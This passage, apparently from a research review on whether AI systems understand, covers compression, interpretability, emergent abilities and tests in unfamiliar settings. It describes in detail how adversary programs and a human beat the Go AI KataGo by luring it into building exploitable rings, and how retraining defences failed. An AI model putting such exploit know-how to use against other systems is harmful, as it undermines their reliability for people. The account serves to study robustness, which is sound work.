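The hypothesis fits the taxi and orbit networks well. Vafa and colleagues also describe their networks as relying on heuristics that work for one task and fail on others, and they cite an analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" inside an Othello network. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, because Freeborn says only that fractured understanding is common and accepts that some networks do better. It would be more informative if it predicted which ones. He suggests that a network needs a simple rule to find and some pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, and says that without weight decay a network would keep memorising modular addition indefinitely. Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network is a counterexample, because it found the rule without weight decay.

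### Whether networks keep only what training requires

Another explanation is that these networks have kept exactly what their training task required and are not fractured. An orbit network is trained to predict positions, which it can do without representing a force. An Othello network is trained to predict legal moves, so it doesn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same ones. On this view, lacking Newton's law is no more a failure of understanding in the orbit network than lacking a theory of heat is in the thermostat.

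This explains what the networks lack better than it explains what they learn. In modular addition, a network that has memorised the training pairs already gets them all right, yet it goes on to learn a rule that covers thousands of pairs it has never met. A defender could reply that weight decay is part of the task and rewards the network for finding a more economical solution. That is reasonable for the transformers, but it doesn't explain the networks that generalised without weight decay.

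The Othello results also cause difficulties. A transformer can look back at the whole list of moves for each prediction, so in principle it could work out the legal moves from that list each time and never represent the rest of the board. Yet linear probes can read nearly the whole board from the model's activations. Working out the whole board first may be the simplest way to find the legal moves, in which case the task requires more knowledge of the board than it seems to.

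The other networks in Vafa and colleagues' table do not have this freedom. An RNN, for instance, takes in one move at a time and carries forward only a fixed quantity of numbers. If two boards allow the same moves now but different ones three moves later, an RNN that represents them identically will eventually make mistakes. The RNN's predictions were legal more than 99% of the time, so it must usually have represented such boards differently. Yet in the inductive-bias probe it had one of the largest gaps between boards with different legal moves and boards with the same ones. The probe therefore shows which distinctions a network relies on most when it learns something new, and the network may represent others that the probe doesn't reveal.

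Whether the taxi networks needed a coherent map depends on what counts as their task. An incoherent map was good enough for giving plausible turns on ordinary journeys, but the networks had not learned to reach the destination from wherever the taxi happened to be. Predicting the next turn more accurately on ordinary journeys would not have helped much with that.

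## Comparisons of large language models by size

The taxi and orbit networks learned to predict sequences from small worlds without fully recovering the rules behind them. Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but from text on almost every subject. Companies have built these models in many sizes, and if understanding comes with scale, the larger ones should understand more.

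### Sutskever's detective story

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought GPT-4 understood more than earlier models because it predicted the next word more accurately. He explained why in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recorded the day after GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and unclear clues, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. Sutskever argued that a model that gets better at predicting that name must be getting better at understanding the story.

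His general argument is that text is a "projection of the world". What people write depends on what they think, want and see, so to compress their writing very well, a network has to represent the process that produced it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel much the same thing that month.

Sutskever had some evidence for this. OpenAI had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. He also pointed out that models trained only on text can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about colours gradually gets into what people write.

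### How a predictor compresses text

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability P, so that the token takes −log₂ P bits to encode. Suppose a sentence begins "When the room got cold, the" and continues "furnace came on". One model uses only how common each word is, while the other also uses the words before it:

| Token | Probability from word frequency | Bits | Probability from context | Bits |
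|---|---|---|---|---|
| furnace | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 |
| came | 1/256 | 8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| on | 1/64 | 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | | 6 |

A method called *arithmetic coding* turns the second model's probabilities into an actual six-bit message:

1. The model divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Say "furnace" gets the quarter from 0.5 to 0.75.
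2. The model divides that quarter in the same way, and "came" gets an eighth of it, from 0.5625 to 0.59375.
3. "On" gets the upper half of that, from 0.578125 to 0.59375.
4. The sender transmits 100101. Read as a binary fraction, these digits pick out exactly this last stretch.

The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers the three tokens. Real probabilities are rarely this simple, but the code for a whole document is at most a couple of bits longer than the sum of −log₂ P over its tokens.

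Training a language model on text adjusts its weights to lower the average of −log₂ P, which is the length of this code. "Next-word predictor" and "text compressor" therefore describe the same thing.

The receiver also needs a copy of the model, which is the L(M) part of the description length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, measured how much this matters by compressing a billion bytes of Wikipedia:

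| Compressor | Size of compressed text, as a share of the original | The same, with the model's weights added |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard file compressor | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla with 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model compresses the text best, but its weights take up 140 times as much space as the original text. The small transformer has the best total in the last column.

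Whether a language model compresses text when its own size is counted depends on how much text there is. DeepMind trained the largest Chinchilla model on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5,600 gigabytes of text at roughly four bytes a token. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, or 2.5% of that. If the model shortens the text to about a tenth of its length, the weights and the encoded text together come to about an eighth of the original, so the model compresses its training text even when the weights are counted.

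Chinchilla compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It had been trained mostly on text and was adapting to patterns within each stretch of data, so its compression is hard to count as understanding what the photographs show.

The largest model's compression rate of 8.3% is about two-thirds of a bit per character. At that rate, an 80,000-word novel of about 450,000 characters takes about 300,000 bits to encode. Suppose the detective novel in Sutskever's example is this long and has five suspects. A model that ignores the clues gives each suspect a probability of 1/5, so it needs 2.3 bits to encode the murderer's name. A model that works out the answer with 90% confidence needs 0.15 bits. Solving the mystery therefore saves about 2.2 bits, which shortens the encoded novel by less than one part in 100,000.

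A model could therefore predict detective novels very well without ever solving a case. Sutskever could reply that following the clues also helps to predict what the suspects say under questioning, and that small improvements in prediction add up over millions of books. That seems right for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect, and their average score doesn't show which parts of the story they have missed.

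### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they measured how many bits per character about 30 publicly available models needed to compress recent text of a matching kind. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95, so scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell.

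The correlation between compression and test scores held for models from different companies. But it can't show that compression produces understanding, because most of the models that compress better are also larger and were trained on more text with more computation. Any of these differences could improve both compression and test scores, just as children both reach higher and read better as they get older. Benchmark scores also measure only competence, which may not amount to understanding.

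A better test is to hold compression fixed and see whether ability still varies. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by training several networks to the best possible prediction score on simplified artificial data. Larger networks still did better on later tasks than smaller ones, as did networks that trained for longer after their prediction score had stopped improving. Compression therefore doesn't account for everything that scale adds, at least in these simplified settings.

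Reinforcement learning can change benchmark scores without further training in text prediction. Huang and colleagues had studied *base models*, which were trained only to predict text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model and rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. Its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. On a graph of benchmark scores against text compression, the trained model would be far above the line for base models unless it had also become much better at predicting ordinary text, which its training did not reward. Compression could still be what matters, because reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that the base model acquired by predicting text. But the result means that a benchmark score is a poor measure of how well a model compresses.

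Sutskever had become more doubtful about size by November 2025, when Patel interviewed him again in *Ilya Sutskever*. He denied that making models a hundred times larger would transform everything, and he thought that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but is less useful at work than a talented student who practised for 100. He suspected that companies had unintentionally designed their reinforcement learning around the benchmarks. These are informed impressions rather than measurements, but they come from the person who made the strongest case for the opposite view of prediction.

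### Why larger models need not memorise more

A larger network can memorise more answers, so one might expect it to generalise worse. Mathematicians study this by proving bounds on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source.

Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, set out one such bound, which Zakerinia and colleagues proved in 2025. A system learns n tasks from m examples each, and l is the number of bits needed to encode all the task models together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

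√((l × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2mn)).

The bound on the gap doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as one with a thousand if both compress to the same length. For ten tasks with 10,000 examples each and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.19 if the models together compress to 10,000 bits, and at most 0.06 if they compress to 1,000 bits. If the tasks share structure, the models can be jointly encoded in fewer bits, which lowers the bound.

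*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It considers models whose training data grows in proportion to their size, which is roughly the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. The paper bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new text. The bound depends on the number of weights per token of training data, how much the model's prediction error varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when each weight is stored in only a few bits. The first stays constant as the models grow and the other two shrink, so the bound is smaller for larger models. Larger models have more room for a lookup table, but they also have more text to fit.

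These bounds apply to new text from the same source as the training text. They give no guarantee about changed conditions, so they support claims of competence more directly than claims of robust competence.

Larger models also memorise more. Gan and colleagues describe experiments in which larger models could recite more training text, and others in which the number of facts a model could store rose in proportion to its size. Models seem to gain both general rules and stored answers as they get larger.

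The total description length, L(M) + L(D|M), does not distinguish between its two parts, which is a problem if only one of them relates to understanding. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates them by choosing the model that minimises this total among all models that can run within a given limit on computation. The length of that model, L(M), is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure a learner with limited computation can extract from it. The rest, L(D|M), is what still looks random to that learner.

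If the rule for the furnace log is the best available model, the log has 60 bits of structure and about 67 bits of apparent randomness. A thousand coin tosses and a log of all zeros both have almost no structure, though the zeros compress far better. The split between structure and randomness also depends on how much computation the learner has. A short program can produce numbers that look random to anyone without its secret starting value. A learner with unlimited computation could find that value and compress the numbers to almost nothing, but a limited learner has to treat them as noise.

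Finzi, Qiu and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run by adding up how far the prediction error at each step is above its final level. This is close to the measure of complexity that Yang and colleagues used for image networks. Epiplexity is a better candidate than compression rate for measuring what a model has learned, since easily compressed data may contain little to learn. But it counts all kinds of structure equally, so 60 bits about how planets move count the same as 60 bits about how astronomers abbreviate their tables, and the problem of the stenographer remains.

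### What models lose when they compress concepts

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) found that people and language models balance compression and detail differently. The paper used classic psychological studies in which people sorted familiar things into categories, such as birds and furniture, and rated how typical each thing was of its category. For example, most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

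The researchers grouped the same words by the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models use to represent them. The models' broad categories were quite similar to people's, but the vectors only weakly reflected how typical each thing is of its category. The researchers also gave each set of categories a score that combines two measures. One is how many bits it takes to say which category a thing belongs to, and the other is how much the things within a category differ. By this score the models' categories were more efficient than people's. Some small models of an older type matched human categories better than much larger models did.

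The models compressed more than people do but lost distinctions that people find useful, which suggests that more compression does not mean more understanding. For example, the human concept of a bird is more useful to somebody who wants to know whether an animal can fly away. Similarly, in the case of the heating controller with eight rooms, two equally short records differed greatly in value because they kept different facts.

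The finding doesn't refute Sutskever, because he was talking about compressing text, and Shani and colleagues measured how models compress categories. A model can predict sentences about penguins well even if its vector for the word "penguin" alone is close to its vector for "robin". The model may distinguish the two only when the words occur in a sentence. To find out what a model distinguishes in context, researchers have to look at its internal activity while it processes whole sentences.

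### Impossible events and nonsensical ones

Chilling a drink with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is nonsensical. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that people readily distinguish impossible events from nonsensical ones, although they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. The distinction must therefore rest on something other than likelihood.

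Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, a Brown University study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for these distinctions inside language models. The method is simple:

1. Take pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (nonsensical).
2. Record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the full stop that ends each sentence.
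3. Subtract one list from the other and average the differences over many pairs. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity.
4. For a new pair, see which sentence's activity lies further along that direction.

The researchers derived the directions from the sentences in *Shades of Zero* and tested them on three other collections. Some of the new sentences described biologically impossible events, such as being born with two wings. Some used the same words in a different order, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". Others had misleading word associations. For example, research funded by a microscope is nonsense even though the words are related, while research funded by a traveller is only unlikely.

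In models with at least two billion weights, the directions sorted the pairs at least as well as the probabilities of the sentences did. The advantage was largest for the misleading pairs, where the wrong sentence systematically had the higher probability. In smaller models the directions worked less well, and they were worse than the probabilities at telling probable events from nonsensical ones.

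The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order. Even small models separated nonsense from everything else. The distinction between probable and impossible events came next, then the one between probable and improbable events, and finally the one between improbable and impossible events, which young children also find hard. Lepori and colleagues saw the same order across models of different sizes, successive stages in the training of one model, and successive layers within a model.

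The directions also matched people's disagreements. The researchers used a sentence's position along three directions to predict what share of people would call the event possible, and compared this with a prediction based on the sentence's probability. These are some of their examples, from a model with nine billion weights:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from directions | Prediction from probability |
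|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This is better evidence for the claim about scale than a benchmark score, because it concerns the models' internals. *Shades of Zero* had found that the probabilities models gave to the different kinds of event did not change substantially with size, so comparing outputs alone would have missed the improvement.

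The threshold of two billion weights is less certain. The study covered 11 models. Four of the six below the threshold were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and trained on far less text than the newer models, so part of the gap may come from training data. The distinctions also emerged during the training of a single model with seven billion weights, so size can't be the only cause. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

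It is also unclear what the directions represent. Positions along the direction from impossible to nonsensical correlated mainly with people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture. A model could learn how easy a sentence is to picture from the way people write, without learning why freezers don't bake cakes. Lepori and colleagues suggest a more precise test using sentences that break different laws of physics in controlled ways.

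The researchers also checked whether the directions affect what a model writes. After "Someone fed the child with a", one model normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When they pushed its activity towards "impossible", it wrote "new song" and "video game". Across two models and 30 openings, the continuations became more surprising in the expected order. But many continuations were fragments or didn't fit the category, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

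### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort findings of this kind into three tiers. They hold that understanding something means grasping the connections within it, and each tier concerns a different kind of connection.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed its activity at ten times the normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model's reply was that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore affects behaviour, though researchers still debate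 how reliably the method used to find it recovers the features a model uses.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things by facts about them. Some layers of a language model multiply the incoming activity by a table of weights. Training can set those weights so that activity along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction produces activity along an "in San Francisco" direction, which later layers can use. The Othello network's record of the board also belongs to this tier, because it is a set of facts that changes with every move.

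*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The main example is the network that learned modular addition by turning numbers into angles. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets most of philosophers' conditions for explanatory understanding.

The tiers differ in how much they establish. A weight that links the bridge to San Francisco stores one fact, which LOOK-UP could also store. That fact becomes part of a model only if the system can combine it with other facts to work out something new. The modular-addition network has a real rule but can only use it to add, so the objection to Levesque's Book B also applies to it.

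Beckmann and Queloz's other main finding, which complicates all three tiers, is that a large model usually runs several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at around 92 and others that work out that its last digit is 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "sport" and raises the probability of every sport, while another responds to the name and raises only that of basketball.

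Bad mechanisms in a model can override good ones. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other parts respond to whether the statements are plausible. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. Even the Othello network seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simple rules of thumb are good enough by then.

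In 2025, Merullo and colleagues partly separated a model's stored answers from its general mechanisms by finding and removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have some understanding but do not seek simplicity as people do. Nothing in their training forces them to drop a crude method once they have a better one. The modular-addition transformers did lose their stored answers, but they had only one task, and their training penalised large weights heavily relative to that task. A large model has thousands of tasks and enough room to keep several methods for each.

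This mixture of principles and rules of thumb is still a compressed description of the training text, but it counts against the idea that compressing well leaves a model with a few clear principles. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also use both, but think people are better than models at noticing when a rule of thumb should give way.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. The paper calls these abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If understanding emerges in the same way, a model might have it even though a slightly smaller one does not.

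Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a steady improvement on each token gives these scores:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
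|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply, though the model itself doesn't change suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by scoring them strictly enough.

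This explains many cases but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved, even when the marking gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same prediction error did about equally well. These results suggest that some abilities have a real threshold, which a smaller model can also reach if it trains on enough text.

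How answers are marked matters in practice, because a sum with nine of its ten tokens correct is still wrong. But the mechanism is better evidence about understanding than the score is. In the modular-addition networks, Nanda's group found that the part that performs the trigonometry had formed gradually before the stored answers began to disappear and accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly.

That happened during training in one small network, and growth in size could work differently. The Brown study's gap at two billion weights isn't enough to show a sudden change, because the largest model below it was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Showing one would take a series of models on both sides of the gap, all trained on the same text.

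## Tests of competent systems in unfamiliar situations

Large language models hold both general rules and stored answers, and a correct reply to a familiar question could come from either. Unfamiliar situations are a better test of whether a model is using general rules, because stored answers are less likely to cover them. Detours, for example, showed that the taxi networks had a bad map. Researchers have run similar tests on programs that play Go, work out unknown games and find their way through mazes.

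### From brittleness to lack of understanding

AI systems often make unpredictable errors and fail on cases that differ only slightly from those they trained on. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, treat this *brittleness* as a key sign that a system lacks understanding. In their view, people understand things through compressed mental models of cause and effect, which let them make reliable predictions in new situations.

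One of their examples is a test of BERT, an early language model from Google. Each question gave a short argument and two statements, and BERT had to choose the statement consistent with the argument. One argument held that felons should have the vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose it for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT scored nearly as well as people. But a research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the answer. When researchers altered the questions so these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing.

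This is good evidence against understanding because removing the clue should make no difference to somebody who follows the arguments. Making the arguments longer would have been a worse test, since readers who understand them would also make more mistakes.

One reply is that people who understand a subject also make mistakes. If a tenant puts a bookcase in front of an air vent and the caretaker doesn't know, the caretaker will be wrong about how fast that room warms up but right about the other rooms. The caretaker's model of the building is out of date in one place. At other times the model may be accurate, but the caretaker may be too tired to use it well.

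Queloz and Beckmann's idea that understanding produces patterned mistakes helps here, but the mistakes are evidence of understanding only if they follow from some view of how the domain works, as the caretaker's do. LOOK-UP's failures also have a pattern, since they happen exactly at the times missing from its table, but they don't follow from any such view. The reply carries less weight on an ability-based account, because someone who often fails when conditions change lacks part of the ability, whatever the reason.

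Success is also hard to interpret. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests suited to people may not suit language models, which can use correlations too subtle for people to notice. They also ask whether such correlations should still be called shortcuts if they produced abilities equal to human understanding.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is an open-source program that learned the game mostly by playing against itself.

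Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat fixed versions of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against them, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*. The researchers estimated that KataGo was much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it with that much search. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

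Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by tricking it into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

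KataGo has this weakness even though it has an exact world model. Its search applies the actual rules of Go, so it can always work out what a stone will do to the board, whereas MuZero has to learn this. But because no program can search every continuation to the end of the game, KataGo relies on a neural network to judge which groups are safe, and the network misjudges rings. A system can therefore predict the result of each action perfectly and still fail to grasp how larger parts of the domain depend on one another. The adversary wins less often when KataGo uses very high visit counts, which fits this explanation because deeper search relies less on the network's judgement.

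### What retraining achieved

In December 2022 the KataGo team began setting up 0.08% of its practice games with the trick already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the trick when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

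Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails for large groups. They estimated that the transformer reached the level of top human players.

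None of the defences held against an adversary trained to beat it:

| Defence | KataGo-style player's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The successful attacks in this table all used rings, which differed in their size and in the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against each version about equally easily. The networks learned to resist the versions they had met but were much worse at resisting new ones. They seem to have learned something closer to a list of dangerous shapes than the one short rule that covers every ring, which is that a ring is captured like any other group, by filling the empty points next to it.

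The network that went through nine rounds of training did a little better than that description suggests. A new adversary, trained without access to the earlier rounds, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had given partial protection against attacks it did not include.

The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

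One objection is that the test is harsher than anything human professionals face, because the adversary could play a frozen opponent over and over until it found a flaw. People also keep learning, so someone who lost once to a ring would look out for rings in the next game, while the frozen network would lose in the same way again. This explains part of the difference between people and KataGo, but not why the networks did so poorly on new rings after training on many others. Tseng and colleagues also judged robustness partly by a modest standard, that nobody should be able to make the program commit game-losing blunders that a human would not.

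These results are for networks from 2024 or earlier. Training to correct blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. On 29 July 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official release to support transformers, which it describes as stronger than all earlier models. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt that a transformer alone would remove the weakness, but it tested a much weaker player.

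A week before that release, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the deciding game he concentrated on securing territory. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the handicap. The match is evidence about how strong KataGo is in ordinary play, but has little bearing on whether the rings still work. Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether to keep calling such programs superhuman.

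### Games without instructions

KataGo is given the rules of Go and the condition for winning. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player is told neither the rules nor the aim. In a game called cd82, for example, one button rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the top-left corner. The player has to discover all of this by trying things and watching what happens. Later levels can introduce new rules. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

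ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on games that ARC Prize does not release publicly, but the replays came from public games. The foundation's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

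Models most often failed by noticing what a button did but not how it fitted into the game. Opus had correctly described both the rotation and the paint by its sixth step in the game cd82, but it never combined them into a plan to turn the container, dip it and recreate the pattern. In another game, it found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the aim.

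ARC Prize describes this as a true local effect with a false world model. But in this report's terms, knowing that a button rotates the container is part of a world model. Opus mainly lacked knowledge of the goal in these two games. A player can know what every button does without knowing what counts as winning, so a low score on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect ignorance of either.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and used actions to test those games' rules. They failed to recognise that the situation was unfamiliar, which resembles the fielder's problem of choosing the right rule from a toolbox.

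Success on one level of a game can be misleading evidence of understanding. In the game ka59, Opus beat the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Opus's mistakes in ka59 formed a pattern, and they followed from its theory of clicking. By the standard I applied to the caretaker, they suggest that Opus had a model of the game, though a wrong one.

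According to ARC Prize, Opus had the "wrong compression" while GPT-5.5 failed to compress. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Pong and other games instead of acting on it. ARC Prize did not measure description lengths, so "compression" is a metaphor here, but the two-part code explains why wrong compressions are easy to acquire. After a single short level, a false rule about clicking may describe the observations in as few bits as the true rule. L(D|M) rises for the false rule only when the second level produces observations that the rule predicts badly.

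The models' written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not describe what determined their actions. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize took it from separate runs set up to draw out more explanation. The evidence about Opus in ka59 is stronger because its actions fitted the theory it had written down.

### What the rise in scores shows

The failures in these replays were soon out of date. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's newer model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

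Astra's two scores come from different *harnesses*, the programs that pass the state of the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage Astra's context, the information available to the model at each step. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time.

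The rise in scores shows that some language-model agents can work out an unfamiliar game. The replays could not rule this out, because they showed brittleness in only one system. If the test games stayed out of the training data, a stored list of moves is an unlikely explanation for the new scores, since a player that has never met a game has to learn from its own actions what the buttons do.

The cause of the improvement is much less clear. Astra and Opus 5 differ from the earlier models in training and probably also in size, and no one has published a comparison that changes only one of these. The companies may also have trained their models on similar games, in which case exploring a game without instructions would be a familiar task even though each test game was new. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the claim about scale.

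Only the effect of the harness is fairly clear. It raised Astra's score by 37 points with no change to the model. One likely reason is that a long game produces more information than a model can keep available, so by the third level it may have lost a rule it discovered on the first. Some of the earlier failures could therefore have been failures of memory rather than understanding.

A sceptic could answer that a harness that selects which information to keep does part of the work of understanding. This is a practical form of the systems reply to Searle's Chinese Room. How the work is divided doesn't matter if we are asking whether the whole system is robustly competent, but it does matter if we are asking whether the language model understands the game, and for that question the standard score is the better guide.

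The scores also do not measure the share of games solved. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of both ka59 and the mirror game but scored only 2.04% and 0.15% on them, so the earlier models had learned somewhat more than one would guess from their averages of under 1%. Replays would be more informative than scores, particularly about whether Astra carries a correct theory from one level to the next or finds a new way through each time.

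### A language model in a maze

A player can fail at ARC-AGI-3 because it explored badly, forgot something or misunderstood the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that removed most of these possibilities. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, move through mazes one step at a time, and looked inside it as well. The model could always see the whole maze as text and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

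The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty rooms to narrow corridors. The researchers generated ten mazes for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density and let the agent try each maze ten times, for a total of 3,000 attempts. They ended an attempt once the agent had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

The agent's moves matched the best ones less often in larger mazes, in mazes with more walls and at greater distances from the goal. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze or swapped the start and the goal. Like the altered questions for BERT, these changes do not alter the underlying problem, so the result suggests that the agent was not relying on familiar positions or directions.

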